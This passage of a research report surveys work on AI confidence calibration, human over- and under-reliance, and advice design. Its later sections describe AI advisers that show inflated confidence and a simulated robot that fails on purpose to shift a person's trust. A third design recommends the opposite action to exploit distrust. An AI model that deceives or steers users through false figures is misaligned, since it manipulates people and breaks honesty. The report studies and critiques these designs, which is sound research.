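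The resulting model was much better calibrated than versions trained only to be factual, and at least as accurate. This held for human and simulated readers on trivia questions, and for simulated readers on science questions and biographies, which were not part of the training. Readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the evaluation tested whether the text conveyed the right confidence, not whether people would combine it well with their own knowledge.

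Band and colleagues considered training directly on the results of users' decisions but judged those results too hard to obtain. Their method avoids specifying anyone's stakes, but the logarithmic score still has its own weights, and these affect which errors an imperfect model makes.

Later work brought the model's confidence into the training of reasoning models, which usually rewards only correct answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that a wrong answer then earns the same reward whether it was a confident error or a cautious guess, so calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score of the model's stated confidence.

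This reward favors answers that are more likely to be right, even though a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. An answer with probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 and one with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.25. With a logarithmic penalty instead, the 50% answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, and the model would score higher by giving the wrong answer.

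*RL-ARC* (2026) uses a similar combination of correctness and Brier score. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to attach confidence scores to the sentences in longer texts. Developers using its method can penalize confident errors more than uncertainty, but depending on how they do this, the training could stop rewarding honest probabilities.

Readers may also disagree about what a phrase like "fairly sure" means. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore represents the confidence a statement conveys as a distribution across readers. It corrects the distribution's average, then rewrites the text to match.

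Ordinary models still fall short of the calibration this approach needs. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, cites growing evidence that they are often systematically overconfident. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found persistent mismatches between the confidence models express in words and the probabilities they assign internally, and worse performance outside English. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models without extended reasoning and found that their stated confidence predicted whether they would later answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

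*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers and allowed several frontier models to abstain. The models' stated confidence didn't change with the penalty, and they almost never abstained, even when extreme penalties made frequent abstention the best policy. The paper concludes that calibrated confidence may not be enough for trustworthy AI. But a probability shouldn't change with the penalty for being wrong, and a model's failure to abstain when it should is a good reason to leave the decision to the user.

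### An experiment on miscalibrated confidence

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. Participants guessed whether each photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 70% of photos in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People working alone were right 65.1% of the time.

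Each participant did ten practice photos and then thirty more. In the first experiment, 126 people received no information about whether the AI's confidence was accurate. In the second, another 126 learned before the practice photos whether the AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, and received feedback on their answers during practice. The misuse rates below cover wrong advice that people adopted, and the disuse rates cover right advice that they rejected, so both depend on whether the advice turned out to be right.

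| Average confidence | Told about calibration | Adoption rate | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

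Without help, only 28.6% of people with an underconfident AI recognized that it was underconfident, and only 26.2% of those with an overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident. Both groups gained much less accuracy from the AI's advice than people who saw calibrated confidence did, although the AI was equally accurate in every group.

Telling people about the miscalibration raised these recognition rates to 76.2% and 73.8%, but hardly improved their final answers. People lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although those who knew it was overconfident could have mentally lowered its figures and kept using them. With the overconfident AI, people adopted wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. This suggests that correcting the AI's confidence is better than warning users about it.

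The experiment has limits as evidence for leaving stakes to the user. It measured only accuracy, so it didn't test whether people with different stakes would apply different thresholds to the same number. And "calibrated" here meant only that average confidence matched average accuracy. (In some other experiments, overstated confidence has improved people's decisions, which is the main evidence for optimizing outcomes directly.)

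### Whether people can use a calibrated number

People may not act well on a model's confidence even when it is calibrated. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that they may trust a precise number too much despite good overall calibration.

Another difficulty is that users often have information of their own. Suppose that when an AI states 70% confidence, its answers are right 70% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when the user was already leaning toward the same answer and 50% of the time when the user was leaning against it. A user whose threshold for following the AI is 60%, and who takes the stated confidence at face value, will follow it in both cases. In the second case this is a mistake, because the AI's accuracy is below the user's threshold.

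*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this problem with 703 people playing an online card game. The researchers varied how closely the AI's confidence aligned with the players' confidence in their own predictions, and players tended to do better when the alignment was closer. Adjusting the AI's confidence so that it was calibrated at each level of the players' confidence improved both the alignment and the results. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that perfect alignment makes it possible to learn the best decision policy more efficiently.

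This objection applies to giving everyone the same number, but the adviser could give users different numbers that are all accurate. In the example above, the adjustment would replace 70% with 90% or 50%, depending on how confident the user was. The adviser would need to know the user's confidence, but still wouldn't need to know their stakes.

More troubling, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved toward the AI's displayed confidence, while their accuracy stayed the same. This made most participants' self-confidence less well calibrated. Someone choosing between their own answer and the AI's needs an accurate sense of how reliable each is, and showing the AI's calibrated confidence may improve their judgment of the AI while worsening their judgment of themselves.

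### When accurate advice discourages further search

A doctor who receives an AI's advice can still order tests or review a patient's records before choosing a treatment. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a user who receives advice, chooses how much more information to gather, and then acts. The user interprets the advice correctly and weighs the value of more information against its cost. Decision quality is the expected payoff of the final action, without subtracting the cost of gathering information.

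In the main example, 30% of patients have a low-risk condition, for which treatment is worth 1. Another 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful, with a value of −3, and 10% have a severe condition, for which treatment is worth 3. Not treating is worth 0 in every case. Without AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to investigate. The decision quality is 0.364, and subtracting 0.244 for the investigation leaves a net value of 0.120.

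With an AI that identifies every severe case without error, the doctor treats those patients, which contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Of the remaining patients, one third have the low-risk condition, and treatment would harm the other two thirds. Further investigation is no longer worth its cost, so the doctor treats none of them. Decision quality falls by about 17.6%, to 0.300, because low-risk patients whom treatment would have helped now go without it. But the doctor saves the whole cost of investigating, so the net value rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

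Chen and colleagues prove that this problem can't arise when there are only two possible states, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", and the cost of a search depends on how much it reduces the user's uncertainty. Under those conditions, advice never lowers decision quality, whatever actions and payoffs the user has. Advice about two states can only change how likely the user thinks each one is, whereas advice about three or more can also divert the user from one distinction to another. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the X-ray decision as long as the only question is whether the patient has cancer.

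Unequal stakes can cause harm in a different way. In a second example, a user sorts cases into three serious categories, worth 30 each when correctly identified, and a routine category worth 5. Advice that makes the routine category more likely can shift the user's attention toward it and away from telling the serious ones apart, though decision quality falls by only about 0.6% in this example. Under the standard information-theoretic cost of search, this harm can't arise if all categories have equal stakes or if there are only three categories.

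Wherever harmful advice is possible, decision quality can first fall and then rise as the advice becomes more informative. Partial information may lead the user to stop searching even though it is not good enough to replace what they would have found. Chen and colleagues recommend that audits of AI advice record follow-up tests and checks as well as final decisions.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) offers some related evidence from an event-planning experiment. The AI's output left out key information, and participants rarely checked it. People who planned without the AI gave less detailed answers but were more likely to include that information. The advice was incomplete, so the experiment doesn't show that accurate advice would have had the same effect.

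In the treatment example, the doctor benefits from searching less, but the patients bear the loss in decision quality. A doctor who bore all the consequences would still be better off with the AI, although with some other search costs, advice can lower the net value too. Leaving the stakes to the user therefore works best when the person reading the probability also bears the consequences of the decision.

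## The case for pricing trust errors by their cost in the task

Another view is that errors in trust matter only through the payoffs people lose because of them, so researchers and designers should work on the errors that lead to the largest losses. People who hold this view can still favor calibrated probabilities. But no adviser is perfectly calibrated and nobody uses advice perfectly, so researchers and designers have to choose which errors to fix first, and the gap between trust and reliability is a poor guide to that choice.

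Suppose a hospital uses one AI to schedule appointments and another to read X-rays. The staff trust the scheduling tool far too much, but each of its mistakes takes a phone call to fix. They trust the X-ray tool only slightly too much, but they miss cancers as a result. The hospital should work on the X-ray tool first.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* has the most complete method for measuring these losses. It starts from a contradiction in earlier research. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed the AI more often. Yet researchers who examine individual errors find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people followed the AI too often.

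Both findings make sense if people follow the AI in the wrong cases. The framework therefore separates how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. It treats each decision as a choice between the AI's recommendation and the one the person would have made alone, and defines these quantities:

- The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. Cases where the two recommendations agree don't count, because the choice makes no difference.
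- The rational baseline is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is higher.
- The rational benchmark is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, and picks the better bet each time.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the most an ideal decision-maker could expect if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

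In this framework, a person over-relies if their reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and under-relies if it is lower. These terms describe a person's overall rate of reliance, not any single decision, so someone can have the right reliance level and still follow the AI in the wrong cases.

Reliance loss is what a person loses by following the AI too often or too seldom, calculated as the rational benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark. Discrimination loss is what they lose by following it in the wrong cases, calculated as the mis-reliant benchmark minus their actual payoff. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the rational benchmark minus the baseline, which is the most that combining the human and the AI could add.

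Suppose an AI labels 100 X-rays "Normal", and a radiologist working alone would have ordered a scan for each. The label is right on 90% of the 40 clear images and 30% of the 60 cluttered ones. The radiologist can't tell which labels to believe, and follows half the labels in each group. The table shows the expected losses, measured in needless scans, for two weights on a missed cancer.

| | Missed cancer costs 1 | Missed cancer costs 4 |
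|---|---|---|
| Always following the AI | 46 | 184 |
| Never following the AI | 54 | 54 |
| Following it on clear images only (ideal) | 22 | 34 |
| Best way to follow exactly 50 labels | 26 | 59 |
| The radiologist | 50 | 119 |
| Reliance loss | 4 | 25 |
| Discrimination loss | 24 | 60 |

The radiologist follows 50 labels when the ideal number is 40. The loss from those ten extra labels is equivalent to 4 needless scans if a missed cancer is as bad as a needless scan, and to 25 if it is four times as bad. In each column, the reliance loss and the discrimination loss add up to the radiologist's total decision regret.

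We could not tell any of this from the reliance level alone. Guo and colleagues give the extreme case in which neither the human nor the AI has any useful information. Every reliance level then yields the same poor payoff, so a person can be very far from the "best" level and lose nothing.

### Three experiments reanalyzed

The framework's most important result concerns a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations of its answers improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations caused over-reliance.

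Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, whichever kind of explanation they saw, but lost very little by doing so. In their summary, they describe the loss from over-reliance and under-reliance as a small proportion of the total. Most of the loss came from poor discrimination. People with AI advice did better than people alone or the AI alone, but they gained only a small part of what an ideal combination could have added.

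According to the reanalysis, lowering participants' trust in the AI across the board would recover little of the lost payoff, but a designer who read only that they over-relied might try it. It would be more useful to help people recognize the questions the AI gets wrong.

The size of the discrimination loss is less certain than its importance, because few cases in these experiments repeat exactly and researchers can't directly observe how often the AI is right in a given situation. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed that the ideal decision-maker knows how each case turned out. This sets the benchmark too high, so some of the apparent discrimination loss is unavoidable bad luck. They also grouped similar cases and calculated the benchmark from each group's average, which tends to set it too low. Their conclusions held under both methods.

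In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that they would have done better in almost every condition by always following it. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the human's opinion, so an experiment like this can't show much about how people and AI complement each other.

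Lai and Tan had ranked ways of presenting the advice partly by how often people accepted it. Guo and colleagues compared two of these, a heatmap highlighting words in the review and a statement of the AI's accuracy. The reliance loss was similar for both, but people who saw the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. This is a little surprising, since an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review. The figure may have helped people decide when their own judgment was strong enough to override the AI.

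In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's straight away. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have improved how often people followed the AI, without helping them choose which cases to follow it in.

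The method has limits. It assumes that people choose one of two recommendations, but someone estimating a number can settle on a compromise. Discrimination loss may arise because a person misjudges either the AI's chance of being right or their own. A change meant to reduce one of the losses will probably also affect the other.

### Turning error rates into costs

We can't calculate the loss from over-reliance until we convert its rate into a number of errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI systems. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers, and then gave a final answer worth 10 points. Teams under-relied 3.9% of the time and over-relied 1.7% of the time, judged by whether the advice was right.

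These percentages have different denominators. The 3.9% is a share of 998 cases in which the players started out wrong and could have taken a right answer from an AI, so they lost about 39 answers this way. The 1.7% is a share of 666 cases in which they started out right, so they lost about 11. Under-reliance therefore cost about 390 points and over-reliance about 110. The ratio of the costs is about 3.5, although the ratio of the rates is only 2.3. (These counts are approximate. The two denominators add up to more than the 1,440 answers in the study, and the paper's appendix defines over-reliance slightly differently from its main text.)

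Using error rates rather than counts can change which error looks worse. Suppose following wrong advice cost three times as much as rejecting right advice. Weighting the rates by these costs gives 5.1 for over-reliance and 3.9 for under-reliance, so over-reliance looks worse. Weighting the counts gives 33 and 39, so under-reliance still looks worse, as it did before weighting.

In the study, under-reliance did almost equal damage in two situations with very different error rates. When one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other AI had the right one, the under-reliance rate was 64.5%, but there were only 31 such cases, so the players lost about 20 answers. In the other 967 cases, the rate was 2.0%, and they lost about 19. The first situation might be easier to fix because the errors are concentrated in a few recognizable cases.

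Another part of the game shows that bad timing can lose a team relatively few points. The AIs could answer some questions without consulting anyone, earning 10 points for a right answer and usually losing 5 for interrupting the question with a wrong one. Teams could mute an AI they no longer trusted. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best possible moment, but eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have without muting, and they captured 79% of the points that perfect foresight would have gained them.

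### Building stakes into trust measures

Some recent systems include a measure of cost in the quantity they try to improve. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, measure miscalibrated trust by the reward that a team of humans and AIs has lost. Their "trust calibration distance" is

T = total reward from the best choices − total reward from the team's actual choices.

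They treat following someone's opinion as trusting it, so in this report's terms T measures reliance. To reduce T, they use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options using information about the situation and learns from the rewards. The bandit estimates the best answer to each case, then labels each human or AI opinion as one to trust or not, depending on whether it matches that estimate.

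Henrique and Santos tested this on records of past decisions, without showing the labels to any users. One set contained 8,619 diagnoses that endoscopists had made from colonoscopy videos with AI advice. Each correct diagnosis scored 1 point and each wrong one scored −1. The endoscopists scored 5,979 out of a possible 8,619, so T was 2,640. The best of three bandit algorithms would have scored about 7,858, reducing T to about 761. The paper reports gains of 10% to 38% across three sets of records, but no single algorithm was best on all of them, and one would have done worse than the endoscopists.

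T also includes bad luck, because it compares the team with someone who always gets the answer right. T can use any rewards, but the rewards used for colonoscopies treat every wrong diagnosis alike, however dangerous the lesion.

The rewards in another set have a subtler problem, because they seem to measure cost but encourage bad forecasts. People had estimated the risk that released defendants would violate the terms of their release. Henrique and Santos rewarded each estimate with 100 minus its distance from the outcome, which was 100 if the defendant violated the terms and 0 otherwise. If a defendant's true risk is 30%, an honest estimate earns 58 on average, but an estimate of 0% earns 70. In the largest group of records, the best algorithm earned exactly 744,700 points for 11,000 estimates in all 100 runs, which suggests that it gave every defendant the same extreme estimate.

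Biswas's simulation uses a severity-weighted measure of over-reliance. Whenever a user accepts an answer without checking it, the measure adds 1 if the answer is wrong, 0.5 if it is half right, and 0 if it is right. This is more informative than counting every imperfect answer equally. But "severity" here means how wrong the answer is, not how much harm it does, so half-right advice about a drug dose counts the same as half-right advice about a restaurant.

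Biswas treats regret as the main measure because even the best available choice can turn out badly and count as over-reliance. In one set of simulations, users saw colleagues accepting AI answers without checking and copied them. Over-reliance averaged 0.49 and regret 0.22. Showing users when colleagues did check lowered these to 0.00 and 0.07. Making checks easier, without making them visible, raised the share of decisions checked from 4% to 12%, but regret rose slightly, to 0.24.

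Biswas's explanation is that easier checks did not reduce the social pressure. But regret measures how far users fall short of their best available option, and easier checks improve that option, so users could be better off and still have more regret. When a system change alters the payoffs of users' options, designers should look at the payoffs users receive as well as their regret.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, account for stakes differently, by tolerating smaller trust errors where they considered the risk higher. Their prototype chatbot, also called CRiDiT, estimates both the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, it displays a warning and may change how it responds. The tolerance is 0.06 for legal work, 0.07 for finance and 0.08 for hiring.

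They tested it with 15 people over 144 steps of interaction. Although the legal tasks had the tightest tolerance, they exceeded it least often, on 64.0% of steps, compared with 69.4% for hiring and 82.2% for finance, because their gaps were smaller. The tighter tolerance still raised the legal figure, which would have been 54.0% with hiring's tolerance of 0.08.

The estimates were rough. Observers rated the chatbot's behavior by hand, and its initial trustworthiness of 0.925 came from its score on a general knowledge test. As a result, users appeared to trust the chatbot too little at the start of every session, before it had answered anything.

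Even with perfect estimates, a tolerance on the size of a gap would be a poor substitute for measuring the loss it causes in the task. A gap of any size does harm only if it crosses the reliance threshold, so CRiDiT could miss small gaps that do harm and warn about large ones that don't.

### An adviser for unequal costs

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, put costs into the training of the adviser itself. In their system, TeamRules, an expert makes an initial decision, and the AI then either recommends a different one or stays silent. The training minimizes

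a × (loss from the AI's recommendation) + (1 − a) × (loss from the expert's decision) + cost of the interruption,

where a is the estimated chance that the expert accepts the recommendation. The last term applies only if the AI disagrees with the expert, since resolving a disagreement takes time. If disagreeing wouldn't lower the expected total, the AI stays silent.

An adviser trained this way can be useful even if it is less accurate than the expert. In one simulation, the expert was right 83% of the time and an AI trained only for accuracy was right 78% of the time. That AI's advice made the expert's decisions worse. TeamRules, which used the same type of model, improved them when the penalty for interrupting the expert was low enough, because its advice was concentrated on cases where the expert needed help.

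In a further simulation, a missed case of heart disease carried three times the penalty of a false alarm, and interruptions carried no penalty. The simulated expert correctly diagnosed 60% of younger patients with the disease and 95% of all other patients. The expert was more willing to accept advice that a patient was ill than advice that a patient was healthy.

TeamRules disagreed with the expert on 28% of patients. In about 98% of these disagreements, it recommended changing "healthy" to "ill". Its advice lowered the average loss by 0.122 per patient, counting a false alarm as 1, even though the expert made 17.6% more errors with the advice than without it. The reported gains imply about 73 fewer missed cases and 94 more false alarms per 1,000 patients.

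The comparison system lowered the average loss by only 0.002 per patient and led to 41.4% more errors. Like the other system, it weighted errors by how serious they were, but it gave advice on every patient and ignored the expert's weaknesses and willingness to accept advice. The difference between the two systems therefore supports choosing when to advise, not weighting errors by seriousness.

### Whether selective advice informs or steers

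If a missed disease is three times as bad as a false alarm, an "ill" recommendation is worth following when it has more than a 25% chance of being right. TeamRules' recommendations were right in only 35% of disagreements, but this was high enough that the expert was generally right to follow them. An expert who knew both numbers could accept the advice for good reasons.

The simulated expert didn't see the 35%, however. The average confidence TeamRules gave for these recommendations was about 87%. This figure came from how often the rule behind a recommendation had been right for all the training patients it covered, including those on whom the expert would have agreed. It was far too high for the patients on whom they disagreed. (The comparison system was worse, with an average confidence of about 96% and an accuracy of 34%.)

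This matters for experts who weigh the errors differently from the designers. An expert who considers a missed disease only one and a half times as bad as a false alarm should follow an "ill" recommendation only if it has more than a 40% chance of being right. They should reject advice that is right 35% of the time, but they would accept it if they believed the 87%, so the advice steers them toward a choice that their own weighing of the errors doesn't support.

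The training objective also makes steering likely. Because the objective includes the chance that the expert accepts the advice, the system can lower the expected loss by becoming more persuasive or more accurate. In another simulation, Wolczynski and colleagues paired TeamRules with an overconfident expert who judged 90% of men correctly but only 60% of women. TeamRules gave more accurate and more confident advice on women than the ordinary system did, and the expert was almost twice as likely to accept it. Accuracy and persuasiveness improved together in this simulation, but the objective does not penalize the system for overconfident advice.

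Experts can also misread TeamRules when it gives no advice. If an expert judges a patient healthy, the lack of advice is some evidence that the patient is healthy. If the expert judges a patient ill, it is much weaker evidence of illness, because the system almost never recommends changing "ill" to "healthy". An expert who doesn't know this may take the lack of advice as agreement in both cases.

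To address these problems, the adviser could interrupt in the same cases but state how likely it is to be right when it disagrees with the expert, and the costs that made the interruption seem worthwhile. The expert could then see that the adviser was recommending a precaution, and decide whether they agreed with the costs. They might accept its advice less often, but how much less is unclear because all the experts in these tests were simulated.

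### The choice of payoffs

Every result in this approach depends on the payoffs someone chose. TeamRules reduces losses if a missed disease is three times as bad as a false alarm, but the same advice does harm if the two are equally bad. A developer could choose the payoffs that make its product look best.

But leaving out the payoffs is also a choice about how to weight errors. An unweighted count gives every error the same weight, and Guo and colleagues point out that a measure of how far people are from the ideal reliance level also "treats all errors identically". The colonoscopy rewards imply that all misdiagnoses are equally serious, which is at least as debatable as saying that some are three times as bad as others. If the payoffs are explicit, critics can at least see them and object.

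People can also agree on a conclusion without agreeing on exactly how bad each error is. The advice from TeamRules prevented about 73 missed cases and caused about 94 false alarms per 1,000 patients, so it was beneficial if a missed case is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For the comparison system, the threshold is about 2.9. In the quiz, over-reliance would be the bigger problem only if each instance were more than about 3.5 times as bad as an instance of under-reliance. If researchers publish the number of each kind of error, readers can apply their own weights.

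This answers the objection that weighting errors by their stakes is uniquely subjective, but it doesn't show that any particular weight is right. An adviser that only reports calibrated probabilities can let the user decide how much each error matters, but one that decides when to interrupt needs those weights before the user has seen anything.

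## The case for optimizing the outcome, even through a false belief

An adviser that optimizes outcomes gives whatever advice leads people to the best decisions, even if its figures are inaccurate. The argument for doing this is that people misuse accurate figures. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which displaying an AI's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but did not by itself improve their AI-assisted decisions.

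A false probability can lead to a better decision if the user discounts the AI's figures, though it can't help a user who would take an accurate one at face value and compare it with their own reliance threshold. Suppose a patient thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as a needless scan, so they should skip the scan if a "Normal" label is more than 80% likely to be right. The label is 92% reliable, but the patient takes 15 points off any figure that comes from a machine, so they treat the 92% as 77% and have the scan. If the AI had displayed 97%, they would have treated it as 82% and skipped the scan, which would have saved them the equivalent of 0.6 needless scans on average.

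The displayed figure is false, but it makes this patient's trust more accurate. A false figure can also help by creating a false belief that offsets another one. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) considers a person who follows an AI only if its displayed confidence is more than ten points above their own. Suppose this person feels 75% sure of an answer and the AI displays an accurate 80% for a different one. They keep their own answer, even if the AI is usually right in disagreements like this. A displayed 90% would get them to switch. They would then overrate the AI as well as themselves, but they would make the better choice.

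One false figure won't suit every patient. If a patient who considers a missed cancer twenty times as bad as a needless scan believes the 97%, they skip a scan they should have had. Their regret is equivalent to 0.68 needless scans, slightly more than the regret the first patient avoided.

### Inflating an AI's confidence

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested inflated confidence on four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions. Participants identified the period of a painting or the city in a photo, spotted sarcasm in online comments, or judged a person's income level from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice marked on the same slider, and could then adjust their response. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time, and the researchers told participants so. Its confidence was roughly calibrated.

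In the first round, people changed their response after seeing the advice only about half the time, so the researchers modeled their behavior in two stages. In the activation stage, a small neural network predicts how likely a person is to react to the advice. In the integration stage, a second network predicts how much a person who reacts will change their response. Both networks use the person's initial response, the advice and some demographic information.

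The researchers then searched for the display that would minimize the logarithmic loss of people's final answers, according to this model. If c is the AI's confidence in its answer, and L = ln(c / (1 − c)) is the same confidence in log-odds, the display shows

1 / (1 + e^(−(αL + β))).

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the AI's confidence unchanged. Raising β to 1 turns 50% into 73%, 60% into 80% and 80% into 92%, while the recommended answer stays the same. The best β was large, so even advice that was little better than a coin flip appeared fairly confident. Vodrahalli and colleagues took this as a sign that advice does little to help people until its confidence reaches a certain level.

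They tested the result on new participants, 50 for each task, and randomly showed each person either honest or inflated confidence. Among Americans, inflating the confidence improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among people in the UK, who did only two of the tasks, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings, 1.7 for cities, and 5.2 overall.

The tasks favored inflation because the advice was much more accurate than the participants. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for people working alone. With honest advice, people in the first round reached only 75.5%. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 90%, so almost anything that made people follow the advice more often would have helped. The gains were smaller for sarcasm and income, where the advice was right 78% of the time.

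Overstating an AI's confidence can backfire when the AI is only slightly better than its users. In the city-photo experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, the AI was only about five points more accurate than people alone, and its advice helped them less when its confidence was overstated than when it was calibrated.

Vodrahalli and colleagues state that their method is not currently suitable for practical use, and they acknowledge that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user". They aimed to show why designers should model how people respond to advice. They also name several limits. They didn't study experts such as doctors, and the advice was generally better than the participants' own judgments. A model of typical behavior can't predict each individual, and they treated people's behavior as fixed, although users may adapt to an AI over time.

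These experiments counted all wrong answers equally, so stakes play almost no part in them. The paper suggests choosing α and β with a different loss when a mistake would have very serious consequences, but doesn't test this.

### Whether people learn to correct inflated figures

Participants in the inflation experiments never found out which answers were right, so they could not notice that the figures were too high. Li and Steyvers (2026) studied people who did get feedback in *Learning to Trust*. They showed 200 people an animation of colored dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which color had the most dots and its confidence. Participants guessed whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

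The AI was right half the time in every group, but the meaning of its confidence varied. In the overconfident group, the best rule was to believe the AI only when its confidence was above 75%. Participants in this group were right on 55% of the first ten trials and 87% of the last ten, which matched the 86% reached by people who had seen ordinary confidence figures. The share of wrong AI answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%.

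The benefit of inflated confidence may therefore disappear within a few dozen decisions if it depends on people taking that confidence at face value. But this experiment made learning easy. Feedback followed every trial, and high and low confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have been 97% accurate. A radiologist who learns months later, if at all, whether a patient had cancer might go on believing inflated figures for years.

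People had more trouble learning to interpret the AI's confidence when higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong. In that group, 44% of participants failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last twenty trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

### A robot that plans around trust

The table-clearing robot that Chen and colleagues studied influences people's trust through the order in which it picks up objects and through its successes and failures. It has no confidence display and can't speak.

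The robot can't observe trust directly, so its software treats trust as a hidden state with seven levels and updates the probability of each when the person steps in or lets the robot act. The software uses two models fitted to data from 222 online participants. One predicts that trust rises after a success and falls after a failure, and that it falls further if it was high to begin with. The other predicts how likely a person is to step in at each level of trust. The software then plans the actions that should earn the team the highest total payoff, which gives trust no value of its own.

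The robot never failed in the experiments with people, but participants didn't know in advance that it wouldn't, and many stepped in to protect the wine glass. A comparison robot that didn't account for trust started with the glass because it was worth the most. The trust-aware robot started with the three water bottles and left the glass until last. In an online experiment with 201 people, this order made participants 54% less likely to step in for the fish can and 31% less likely to step in for the glass. In a laboratory experiment with a real robot and 20 people, the reductions were 100% and 71%. Teams with the trust-aware robot earned significantly more in both experiments.

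Nobody had to believe anything false for this to work. The robot demonstrated its ability where failure would have cost little, and people drew the right conclusion about the glass. (The same demonstration would have misled them if the robot had been good with bottles and bad with glasses.)

The deliberate failures the paper is known for occurred only in simulation. Chen and colleagues gave the simulated robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass, so the person ought to step in, and allowed it to fail on purpose with any object. Its best policy was to test the person's trust by reaching for the fish can first. If the person let it act, their trust was probably too high, so the robot failed on purpose with the bottles before reaching for the glass. If the person stepped in, their trust was already low, so the robot didn't need to fail. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy had an average payoff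 of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximized trust.

Letting this robot take the glass has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, and stepping in has a payoff of 0. The researchers had lowered the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3, so deliberately failing with all three bottles gives up 0.9. This is worthwhile if it makes the person more likely to step in by at least about 12 percentage points. At the original reward, the increase would have had to be about 38 points.

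The failures give the person a false belief about the bottles in order to correct a false belief about the glass. A robot that could speak could instead just warn people that it often drops glasses, and Chen and colleagues note that human teammates communicate their expectations this way. Their model also assumes that people never suspect the robot of deceiving them. Someone who realized the robot was dropping things on purpose might not respond as the simulation predicts.

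### A robot that takes advantage of distrust

A planner that optimizes only for results may even score higher when people distrust it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear, which is heavy and takes time to put on.

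The simulation compared two assumptions about how people with low trust respond to the robot's recommendation. They either ignore it and use their own judgment (the disuse model) or do the opposite (the reverse psychology model).

Suppose the robot's software assumes reverse psychology and considers only the payoff from the mission. When trust is low, the robot recommends the opposite of the action it calculates to be best, because it expects the person to do the reverse. Very low trust is then about as useful as very high trust. When trust is near the middle, the robot tends to lower it, because in this model a failure changes trust twice as much as a success does.

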